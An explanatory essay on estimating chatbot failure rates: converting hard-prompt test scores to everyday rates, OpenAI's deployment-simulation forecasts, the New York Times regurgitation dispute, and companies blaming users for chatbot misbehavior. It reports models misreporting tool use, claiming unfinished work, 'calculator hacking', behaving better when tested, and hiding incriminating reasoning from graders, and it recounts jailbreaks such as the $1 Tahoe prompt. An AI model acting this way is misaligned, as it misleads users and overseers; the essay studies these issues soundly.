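OpenAI's figures also look different depending on the unit. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of weekly users, so the problem looks seven times as common when we count people. The period matters as well. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly figure would be 0.15%, the same as the weekly one. If everyone had an independent 0.15% chance each week, about 7.5% of people who used ChatGPT every week would show such signs at least once in a year (1 − 0.9985^52). The true yearly figure lies somewhere between the two, and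 finding it requires following the same accounts over time.

Rates this low can still affect many people. At 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, a rate of 0.076% means 76,000 daily conversations with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. If half of those were mislabeled, 38,000 would remain.

By August 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion users, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's data. If 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 1.5 million people, but this estimate is unreliable because the report doesn't say that they all use ChatGPT every week and the percentage is from the previous year. The chatbot also shouldn't be blamed for all of these cases. Some people in any population of a billion are suicidal, and counting how many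 mention it to ChatGPT doesn't show whether the chatbot helped or harmed them.

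## Predicting everyday failure rates from difficult prompts

Logs show how often a chatbot has failed, but a company deciding whether to release a new model has no logs of it yet. It has test results, many of them from prompts that someone chose because they are hard. Turning such results into a rate for everyday use means weighting each kind of conversation by how common it is:

overall failure rate = the sum, over all kinds of conversation, of (share of that kind × failure rate within it)

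Here is an invented example for a million conversations:

| Kind of conversation | Share | Number | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5% | 995,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 10 |
| Led | 0.4% | 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 |
| Attack | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000,000 | | about 114 |

Attacks make up one conversation in 1,000 but cause 100 of the 114 failures, so the company could truthfully say that about 88% of its failures came from people trying to cause them.

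That changes quickly if led conversations fail more often. At 1 failure in 100, they produce 40 failures and the total rises to about 150. At 1 in 10, they produce 400 of about 510, and most of the people who got a bad reply didn't want one. A test made up only of attacks would show the same 10% failure rate in all three cases.

A model can score better on such a test and still fail more often in everyday use. Suppose a new model halves the failure rate for attacks, to 1 in 20, but fails in 1 ordinary conversation in 10,000. Its test score improves, but total failures rise from about 114 to 154, and failures among people who weren't attacking it rise from 14 to about 104.

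A small sample of ordinary conversations can't rule out rare failures. By the rule of three, 1,000 ordinary conversations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 per million. Showing that ordinary use contributes no more than about ten failures per million takes about 300,000 conversations without a failure.

### No single conversion factor

OpenAI has published failure rates for the same model on both difficult prompts and ordinary conversations. Its system cards, the safety reports released with its models, include a test built from real conversations in which earlier models had answered badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model produced forbidden harassment in about 18% of these cases. From a representative sample of recent conversations, OpenAI estimated that the model would do so in 0.056% of turns, a rate about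 300 times lower. OpenAI warns that the difficult set, like its test of hard conversations about suicide, doesn't represent average use.

It would be convenient to divide every difficult-prompt score by 300. But Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, give figures for GPT-5.4 that rule this out:

| Kind of forbidden reply | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies | First rate divided by second |
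|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | none |

On difficult prompts, GPT-5.4 failed two and a half times as often on violence as on sexual content, but in real use it failed eight times as often on sexual content as on violence. Under the formula, both can be true because the difficult set measures the failure rate on hand-picked conversations but not how many such conversations people have.

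OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) nevertheless uses a fixed divisor for one test, which checks whether the model gives stereotyped answers depending on whether the user's name is typically male or female. OpenAI chose prompts meant to be about ten times as hard as normal ones, so it divides the score by 10 to estimate bias in typical use. Dividing by 10 may be roughly right for name-based bias, but the table shows how far off a single divisor could be across several kinds of failure.

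### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's newer method avoids having to estimate the shares at all, because a random sample of real conversations already contains each kind in about the right proportion. The company calls it Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to each message and discard what followed.
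2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a grading model label the replies for known kinds of misbehavior, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 11 kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine kinds of misconduct, such as claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

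GPT-5.4 was the strictest test. The researchers registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were blind, but not made entirely before the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

When the real rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

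Those percentages come from 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the difficult prompts 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test gave no forecast. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7, a much narrower lead. The 13 cases also leave out small changes, and nobody knows which changes will be small until after the release. With those included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

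### How far off the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. Some forecasts were much closer. GPT-5.2 had lied about its use of tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies, and OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.4 would do so in 198. The real figure was 207.

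The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The researchers predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so they expected the behavior to become much rarer, and it tripled instead.

Here, assuming that nothing would change would have given a better answer, as it did surprisingly often. The simulation beat that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better (the p-value was 0.66, where researchers usually want one below 0.05). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. So the simulation is most useful when a new model behaves very differently from the old one, but a company reading the forecasts can't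 be sure which categories have changed that much. A predicted threefold rise could mean that the model has changed or that the simulation is wrong.

Williams and colleagues found that a mistyped figure had made the no-change assumption look worse than it was, and they corrected it even though this weakened the case for their own method.

To find where the errors came from, they also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Neither the model nor the users had changed, so the replayed rates should have matched the real ones. They didn't match for the categories with the largest errors, which means those errors came mainly from the simulated setup. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, and they have since fixed this.

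Replays are especially limited for led outputs because the new model writes only the last reply in a conversation that an older model conducted. If the new model is more inclined to flatter, a replay can't show what happens after it has flattered someone for 50 turns. The researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments, but Allan Brooks's story took three weeks to develop. The forecast rate of replies that encourage emotional dependence was 10.6 per 100,000, while the real rate was 32.1. A slow build-up would cause an underestimate, but the faults in the setup could too.

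The method also can't reliably find very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure at that limit would happen about 5,000 times a day.

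The simulation has an advantage over invented tests because models rarely recognize it as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It did the same for at least 98.9% of conventional tests, including exam questions and coding exercises. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, conventional tests would underestimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

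Graders often need to read a model's written reasoning to tell whether it misled someone on purpose, and this may become harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, in which Astra drew about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than the previous model. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning. Some of the drop could therefore come from graders missing misbehavior, although Astra also did better on several tests of a model's actions.

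### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

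That average is better than one might expect from chats that are two or three years old, but some forecasts were much further off. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the replay on five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the real rate could therefore be anywhere from about one to 110. An outside auditor could use such a forecast to separate common faults from rare ones, but not to dispute a company's claim that a rate had fallen by a third.

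The forecasts were much worse for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. WildChat's short conversations include little of this kind of use, and 3% of the sampled ones contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in these six categories as in the others. That doesn't fit with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misconduct categories, which include these six, so they presumably calculated the two figures differently. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking was an exception, since the replay brought it out at about the same rate as in real use.

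Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error in forecasting misconduct rose slightly, from 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of how often a model hid its uncertainty got about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge whether each reply showed any misbehavior. They compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging invented conversations meant to draw out serious misconduct. Among the 11 models in both rankings, the two methods ordered 53 of 55 pairs the same way.

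This suggests that difficult tests can rank models even when they can't estimate everyday failure rates. But Sheahan and Carroll offer a less favorable explanation. Petri's scores may depend largely on common faults such as made-up facts, in which case both methods would measure general quality. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models, though changing to another OpenAI judge barely altered the order. Ranking quite different models is also easier than predicting the small changes between one GPT-5 version and the next, a task on which the difficult prompts did poorly.

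### Extrapolating from the worst of many prompts

None of these replays can measure a failure too rare to appear in the sample. Jones and colleagues instead take many prompts of one kind, estimate each prompt's chance of producing a bad answer, and look at how the highest estimate grows with the number of prompts.

They found a regular pattern. Let p be the chance of a bad answer for the worst prompt one would expect among n prompts. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln p (the natural logarithm of p with its sign reversed) shrinks by roughly the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75:

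| Number of prompts | −ln p | Chance of a bad answer to the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | about 1 in 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | about 1 in 18 |

A tester with 1,000 prompts can measure the first two rows and calculate the rest. Jones and colleagues do this by taking logarithms a second time, fitting a straight line to the ten worst prompts in the test, and extending it. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

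The main experiments used requests for dangerous information, with 100,000 prompts for each subject. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, based on 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across a wider range of test sizes. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of forecasts, while a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the prompts, not just the worst, did so in 72%.

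An estimate can be good enough to act on even if it could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. If a company expects the worst prompt to fail between 1 time in 5 and 1 time in 500, it knows that a persistent user will get the chatbot to fail, even though its own test found no failures.

The forecast depends on some strong assumptions:

- The test prompts resemble the ones people will send. Jones and colleagues had a model write theirs, and they note that real attackers change their prompts when they learn what works.
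- The pattern continues. They checked it on deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, but a popular chatbot may receive billions of messages.
- The ten worst prompts are typical of the extremes. One lucky or unlucky prompt among them can tilt the whole line.

Measuring each prompt's chance of producing a bad answer also takes a lot of computation when bad answers are rare, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the chance of one particular bad answer. That calculation misses answers that give the same information in other words. Angell and colleagues found a way to count every kind of harmful answer with less computation. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, collect its answers, and give each bad answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

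Suppose the altered copy gives bad answers in 100 of 500 tries, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely from the original. The original's estimated rate is then 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Measuring that rate by testing the original directly would take tens of thousands of tries. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can apply it only to openly available models.

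Extrapolation can estimate how badly a chatbot will do on the worst of a million attacks, but the company must find out separately whether it will receive a thousand attacks or a million. The number of attacks can rise sharply after a release, because people copy successful ones.

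## Comparing forced and everyday copying of news articles by ChatGPT

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Experts for both sides have tested how often ChatGPT copies news articles for ordinary users and how much it copies when someone tries to force it to.

A language model can memorize a passage that appears many times in its training data, for instance because hundreds of websites quoted it. Researchers call it regurgitation when the model later reproduces the passage. The usual way to trigger regurgitation is to give the model the opening of a text and have it write the rest.

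### The accusation of hacking

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023. Exhibit J of its complaint contained examples of OpenAI's technology reproducing Times articles. Two weeks later OpenAI called regurgitation "a rare bug", and in February 2024 it told the court that the Times had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes OpenAI's objection to "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use" and the Times's reply that the accusation was "as irrelevant as it is false".

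The examples were provoked output whether or not this was hacking, since the Times was looking for copies. It is less clear how hard it had to look. In March 2026 OpenAI was still asking for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J, and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

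OpenAI's reply, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, describes the examples as "forced regurgitation" and adds that this "is not how people use ChatGPT". Exhibit J couldn't show whether the second claim is true, because that depends on what millions of people type, and the main record of that is OpenAI's conversation logs.

### How the court came to order 20 million conversations

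In 2024, the publishers asked for logs involving their articles. OpenAI replied that it couldn't readily search its logs, so they negotiated a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, later asked for 120 million, and settled for the 20 million that OpenAI offered. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the 20 million as random consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those of business, education and API customers.

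The two sides then disputed who could read the sample. OpenAI (2025) proposed to search it for text matching the publishers' work and hand over only the relevant conversations, because the rest contained other people's finances, immigration problems and love letters. The publishers, filing as News Plaintiffs (2025), called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence.

Judge Ona Wang, who handles the disputes over evidence, ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. Wang reasoned that any copies in the conversations would be relevant to the publishers' claims, and that evidence of people using ChatGPT for other things would be relevant to OpenAI's defenses. Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI's proposal to search for matching words would have exposed far less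 private material, but it would have found only the kind of copying the search was designed to detect.

### What the experts found

OpenAI published its results in the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief it filed on September 4 asking Judge Stein to decide the case without a trial.

| What the experts tested | Whose experts | Amount | Result |
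|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' conversations | OpenAI's | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim copies (0.00012%) |
| Real users' conversations | Publishers' | Several separate analyses | 0.000002% to 0.00011%, depending on the publisher |
| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | OpenAI's | Over 68,000 answers | No copies |
| Adversarial prompts about 19 articles | OpenAI's | Over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
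| Attempts to force copying | Publishers' | Over 250 million prompts | Partial copies of under 2.6% of the works, averaging under 4.4% of the text of each |

The two sides closely agree on how often ChatGPT copies news articles for real users. If each of the publishers' experts searched only for their own client's articles, we can add their four rates to get about 0.00014%.

The test that found no copies adds little evidence. By the rule of three, finding none in 68,000 answers is consistent with a true rate as high as 1 in 23,000, about 37 times the rate in the logs. OpenAI's expert also asked about only 710 articles, so many of the answers were repeated tries on the same article.

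OpenAI stresses how extreme the publishers' methods were. The publishers' experts used unreleased models and settings available only through the API. But a small percentage of a large archive can still be a lot of articles. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works. The 2.6% is an upper limit and covers only some of the publishers, but they own most of those works, so the experts may have extracted parts of more than 200,000 articles. The 4.4% is an average, so a few articles may have come out nearly whole while most yielded a sentence.

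The forced and everyday rates measure different things, so dividing one by the other would be misleading. The logs give a share of conversations, while the forced tests give a share of articles and a share of each article's text. A like-for-like comparison would need the share of the 250 million prompts that produced a copy, which OpenAI's brief doesn't include.

### From 0.00012% to a billion conversations

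A rate of 0.00012% is 1,200 copies per billion conversations. Because this estimate is based on only 24 cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 770 to 1,800 through chance alone. At the estimated rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 120 copies a day.

Most of these copied passages would be short. According to OpenAI's brief, the longest verbatim passages were 29 and 43 words, which is a sentence or two of a news story and too little to let anyone read the Times for free.

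Counting only verbatim copies misses answers that follow an article closely but change a few words. Including these near-verbatim copies may not add many cases. In a parallel brief against book authors, also titled *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI reports that its expert counted both kinds and still found only 14 cases in the same 20 million conversations. All but two were 32 words or fewer. But that search covered 212 books, and the result might differ for news articles.

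A much looser count gives a much larger number. In 2025, before they had the logs, the publishers and their expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to the case. That is 10,000 to 60,000 per billion, or between 8 and 50 times the verbatim rate:

| What counts | Per billion conversations |
|---|---|
| Verbatim copies | 1,200 |
| Conversations relevant to the publishers' claims or works | 10,000 to 60,000 |

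The second row is too broad to be a rate of copying, because a conversation can be relevant without containing a copied sentence. The number of answers that closely paraphrase an article is probably between the two rows, but neither side has published it. Plain summaries wouldn't help the publishers much. OpenAI quotes Judge Stein's 2025 opinion that works are not "substantially similar" in law when they share only facts and ideas. But OpenAI concedes in a footnote that each claim that an answer is too similar to an article would need its own analysis.

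### The publishers' objections to the sample

On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the logs. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the Daily News who accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". The motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) contains several complaints, some more relevant to the rate than others.

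The publishers accuse OpenAI of destroying billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save, some of them after Judge Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to keep everything. If those chats were like the rest, losing them would not change the measured rate of copying. If people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were more likely to delete their chats, the measured rate would be too low. Some people probably did use it that way, since PPC Land lists custom versions of ChatGPT with names like Bypass Paywall and Remove Paywall. I doubt that most of them felt guilty enough to delete their chats, but nobody has measured this. If one conversation in five is missing, and the missing ones contained copies ten times as often as the rest, the true rate would be 2.8 times the measured one, or about 3,400 per billion.

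The publishers also object that OpenAI made tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them. The compression added work to the search but shouldn't bias the rate, because OpenAI decompressed the sampled conversations.

OpenAI replaced some of the conversations that the publishers had picked for the sample. In one passage of their motion, the publishers count over a million (5%) that OpenAI had deleted, plus 731,402 lost to a "processing error", which comes to nearly 9%. Elsewhere they put the total at 10%, or over two million. Even if OpenAI replaced 10%, and the originals contained copies ten times as often as the rest, the true rate would be only 1.9 times the measured one. The publishers also complain that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web, which would make the sample understate copying from live news pages in particular.

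OpenAI first delivered the sample of conversations in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation, and Judge Wang called it "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed in January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers complain that it still hides some of their names and web addresses. Redactions also bias the measured rate of copying downward. News articles are full of people's names, and if software blacks out a name in the middle of a copied sentence, a search for the exact wording can miss the copy.

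The deletions, substitutions and redactions could each make the published rate too low, and their effects could add up. But for the true rate to reach even 1 in 10,000 conversations, they would have to hide more than 80 copies for every one the experts found. The substitutions are unlikely to have hidden that many, and the deletions could have done so only if they followed a very strange pattern. The effect of the redactions is harder to judge, because testing it would require the original text, which only OpenAI has. Its staff could run the same search on the unredacted conversations and publish both counts.

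The rate is also a poor guide to ChatGPT today, because the sample ends in November 2024 and the case covers only models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. The sample also mixes periods with different safeguards. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and it built a filter that checks answers against passages the models are prone to repeat. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Judge Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce another 88 million logs from before the filter. The experts' first reports identified only 68 alleged copies in 108 million conversations, apparently the two sets combined. That is 0.6 per million, half the rate in the sample. OpenAI considers the older logs unrepresentative, so they are weak evidence about the filter, but they show no sign of widespread copying before it.

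The publishers' most awkward allegation for OpenAI is that the company had already searched its logs for their articles while telling the court for two years that it had no tool to do so. By June 2023, OpenAI had a set of 78 million conversations with personal details removed. If the allegation is right, it could have tested its "rare bug" claim before making it. OpenAI denies obstructing the case and, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), called the publishers' sanctions motion an "end run around proving their case".

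### What each side makes of the numbers

OpenAI argues that users encounter copying too rarely for it to compete with newspapers. It also argues that anyone using the publishers' methods must already have the article, because the prompts contained its title, author or text. Its expert judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 alleged copies from real conversations. This suggests that many of those users had named or quoted the article themselves. If so, some of the everyday copies were also led or provoked. OpenAI compares the 4.4% that the publishers' experts extracted with the 16% of a book that experts extracted in an earlier case over Google's book search, which Google won.

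A user who can paste part of an article into ChatGPT may already have the whole article, but not always, because many paywalled pages show the first few lines for free. A reader could paste those lines in and ask for the rest, which takes no expertise and is roughly what a forced test does. The logs are better evidence of whether people managed this, and they contain very little sign that they did.

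The publishers mainly object to OpenAI copying their archives to train its models. That copying happens before anyone uses the models, so the argument doesn't depend on how often ChatGPT copies articles in everyday use. Forced copying is useful evidence for this argument because it can show that a model has retained parts of an article, however few people ever see them. PPC Land reports that the publishers are holding back their claims over ChatGPT's answers until the court decides on sanctions.

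The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to require the jury to accept that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their work. If the court agrees, that finding would be a penalty for misconduct, not a measurement of how much ChatGPT copies. The publishers' own experts counted almost no verbatim copies.

Judge Stein let the central copyright claims go ahead in April 2025 and has since dismissed some others, but he has not decided whether training on the articles was fair use, OpenAI's legal defense. OpenAI repeated its figure of 24 copies in a brief on October 23, 2026. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) noted that the court had not yet ruled, and OpenAI's chronology of the case, with entries up to October 30, lists no decision on fair use or on the sanctions.

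## Judging a company's claim that users were trying to break its chatbot

OpenAI says the news publishers forced ChatGPT to copy articles and that ordinary users don't do this. Other companies have responded similarly to embarrassing chatbot behavior. Microsoft blamed Tay's tweets on a coordinated attack, Elon Musk blamed Grok's worst posts on users who manipulated it, and a Meta spokesman called a newspaper's test "manufactured".

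This defense usually combines claims about the users' motive (they wanted a bad answer), the chatbot (it would have behaved if they hadn't pushed) and blame, which need to be checked separately. Trolls did flood Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but Tay also credited Hitler with inventing atheism when somebody asked a harmless question about a comedian. So Microsoft was right about the motive and only partly right about the chatbot. A company can be right about both and still be responsible for the result.

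### Checking the claim as fact

An outsider can usually check four things:

1. Were the messages hostile? Words like "manipulated" can cover anything from a copied attack to a sarcastic follow-up question, so it is worth reading the messages themselves.
2. Did neutral messages give the same result? This is the most informative check, because one genuine case shows that hostility wasn't necessary.
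3. Did the company later name a cause of its own? The later statement usually deserves more weight, because engineers have had time to read the logs.
4. What did the company change? Banning accounts or blocking a phrase treats the users as the problem. New instructions or limits for everyone suggest that the company found a fault in the product.

The last check is the weakest, since a careful company may fix things that weren't its fault. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove fault, because allowing it would discourage repairs. Readers can treat a repair as a clue, but not as an admission of fault.

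| Chatbot | First statement | Later statement | Neutral message that also went wrong | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Tay was learning; a day later, users had made a "coordinated effort" | Attackers "exploited a vulnerability" that the company had missed | Was Ricky Gervais an atheist? | Took Tay offline |
| Sydney, 2023 | Long chats confused it, and provoking it took "a lot of prompting" | Internal tests wouldn't typically find such long chats; an executive conceded that his team had missed some complaints | When is the new *Avatar* film showing? | Limited the length of everyone's chats |
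| AI Overviews, 2024 | Some examples were doctored or impossible to reproduce | Many were fakes or came from nonsense searches, but satire, forum jokes and misread pages had caused real errors | Why won't cheese stick to pizza? | More than a dozen things, including its use of satire and forum posts |
| Grok, 2025 | It was "too compliant to user prompts" | A code update had restored instructions that made it match the tone of hateful threads | What do you mean by that? | Removed an instruction about politically incorrect claims and announced a filter for hate speech |

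In all four cases, the company eventually named a cause it was responsible for, but this did not make its first statement false. Fake Google outputs did circulate, and neo-Nazis did goad Grok. The first statements were true of some of the outputs, but readers could easily take them as true of all.

Google and xAI first blamed users and later acknowledged problems in their own systems. Microsoft first attributed Tay's misbehavior to its learning system and later blamed attackers, though it admitted a "critical oversight" in the same post. A company's later statement is therefore not necessarily more complete than its first.

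These are four of the most famous cases, so the table can't show how often the defense fails. A company whose first explanation was complete has no reason to publish a second, and its case is soon forgotten.

### Two customers who did want to embarrass the firm

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, asked the delivery company DPD's chatbot about a missing parcel. JOE's *DPD customer service chatbot swears and says company is 'worst delivery firm'* quotes him as saying, "I was getting so frustrated at all the things it couldn't do". He decided to find out what it could do, so he asked for a joke, then for poems about the company's poor service, and finally got it to swear. IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears* reprints a poem in which DPD shuts down and "everyone rejoiced". Over a million people saw his post about the exchange within 24 hours.

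DPD blamed a technical error rather than Beauchamp. According to Fortune (2024), the company said the error had occurred after a system update the day before and that it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chatbot. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, because the company gave a technical cause for something a customer had plainly asked for.

Both explanations could be true. The update may have removed a restriction, and Beauchamp may have been the first person to take advantage. DPD said it had used AI successfully in its customer chat for years. That fits this explanation, but it would also be true if the earlier version had the same weakness and nobody had asked it for a rude poem. Sending Beauchamp's messages to the earlier version would have settled the question, but only DPD could do that. OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), an AI-written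 entry in a database of incidents, states as fact that the update caused the swearing, then mentions that Beauchamp was testing the bot's limits.

DPD's chatbot was provoked into swearing and writing poems, but it had already failed to help a customer with an ordinary question. That spontaneous failure got far less attention. One of the poems included a complaint that the bot couldn't track parcels.

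The Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a better case that it was the target of a campaign. In December 2023 people discovered that its website assistant ran on ChatGPT and would discuss almost anything. The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3000 Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot* describes one user who got Python code for the equations of fluid flow, and another to whom the chatbot seemed to recommend a Ford. According to The Decoder, Colin Fraser posed as a manager and got the chatbot to cut the price of a used Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and add a weekend at a luxury resort.

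Chris Bakke went further, telling the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to call each reply a legally binding offer. He then asked to buy a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1, and it agreed, adding "no takesies backsies", a phrase Bakke had supplied. The AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* also attributes the reply to this manipulation.

Aharon Horwitz, chief executive of Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, used the common defense that users were trying to break it. Gizmodo Australia quotes him as saying of the pranksters, "In our logs, they were at it for hours". He also said the chatbot had resisted many attempts and had never disclosed confidential data.

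He was right about the users' motive, as the pranksters' own posts prove. His evidence about the chatbot is weaker. "Hours" and 3,000 attempts describe the combined effort of many users, while the exchange that Bakke posted consisted of two messages. Fullpath also published no count of successes, and "most failed" would be true whether 30 of the 3,000 attempts had worked or 1,000 had.

Fullpath's changes are informative too. About a day after the first posts, The Autopian tried the chatbots for its article *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords, Gave Free Access To ChatGPT* and found that they refused every question that wasn't about cars. Futurism reports that Fullpath, which served hundreds of dealerships, took the bot off the Watsonville site. If the company could confine the chatbot to cars in about a day, it could probably have done so before the launch.

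### Who is the author?

If a company's claim survives all these checks and a user really did force the output, the best argument for holding that user responsible is that the user is the output's author. Bakke decided what the chatbot would write, gave it the words, and published the result. The chatbot acted much like a photocopier, and people don't blame a photocopier's maker for what someone copies on it.

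A company's claim that users were trying to break its chatbot gets weaker as the chatbot contributes more of the harmful content. When Tay repeated trolls' tweets word for word, the trolls had written the content. A user who asks for a threatening letter supplies only the idea, and the chatbot writes the threats. Someone who asks for a joke and gets a threat has supplied nothing harmful. So it helps to check how much of the harmful content was already in the user's messages.

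One can also argue that a company shouldn't have to answer for everything users manage to extract from its chatbot. Nobody can test every wording in advance, and a company held to that standard would make its chatbot refuse many requests, including a nurse's question about overdoses. Anyone with a few free hours could also create a scandal by provoking the chatbot.

The first argument against the company is that it knew people would try to break its chatbot. Microsoft wrote in 2016 that it had filtered and stress-tested Tay and had prepared for many kinds of abuse. Google had testers attack AI Overviews before launching it. Both companies expected hostile users but failed to anticipate what those users did. After Tay, no company could reasonably claim to be surprised that strangers would try to make a public chatbot say something vile.

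Microsoft had also been reassured by XiaoIce, a chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China. But XiaoIce had different users on different platforms, so Microsoft couldn't tell from it what 4chan users would do on Twitter.

The company is usually in the best position to prevent the harm, because one fix protects everyone and the company earns money from the product. Similarly, cars aren't meant to crash, but since the 1960s American courts have expected carmakers to take reasonable care to protect people in collisions, because collisions are certain to happen.

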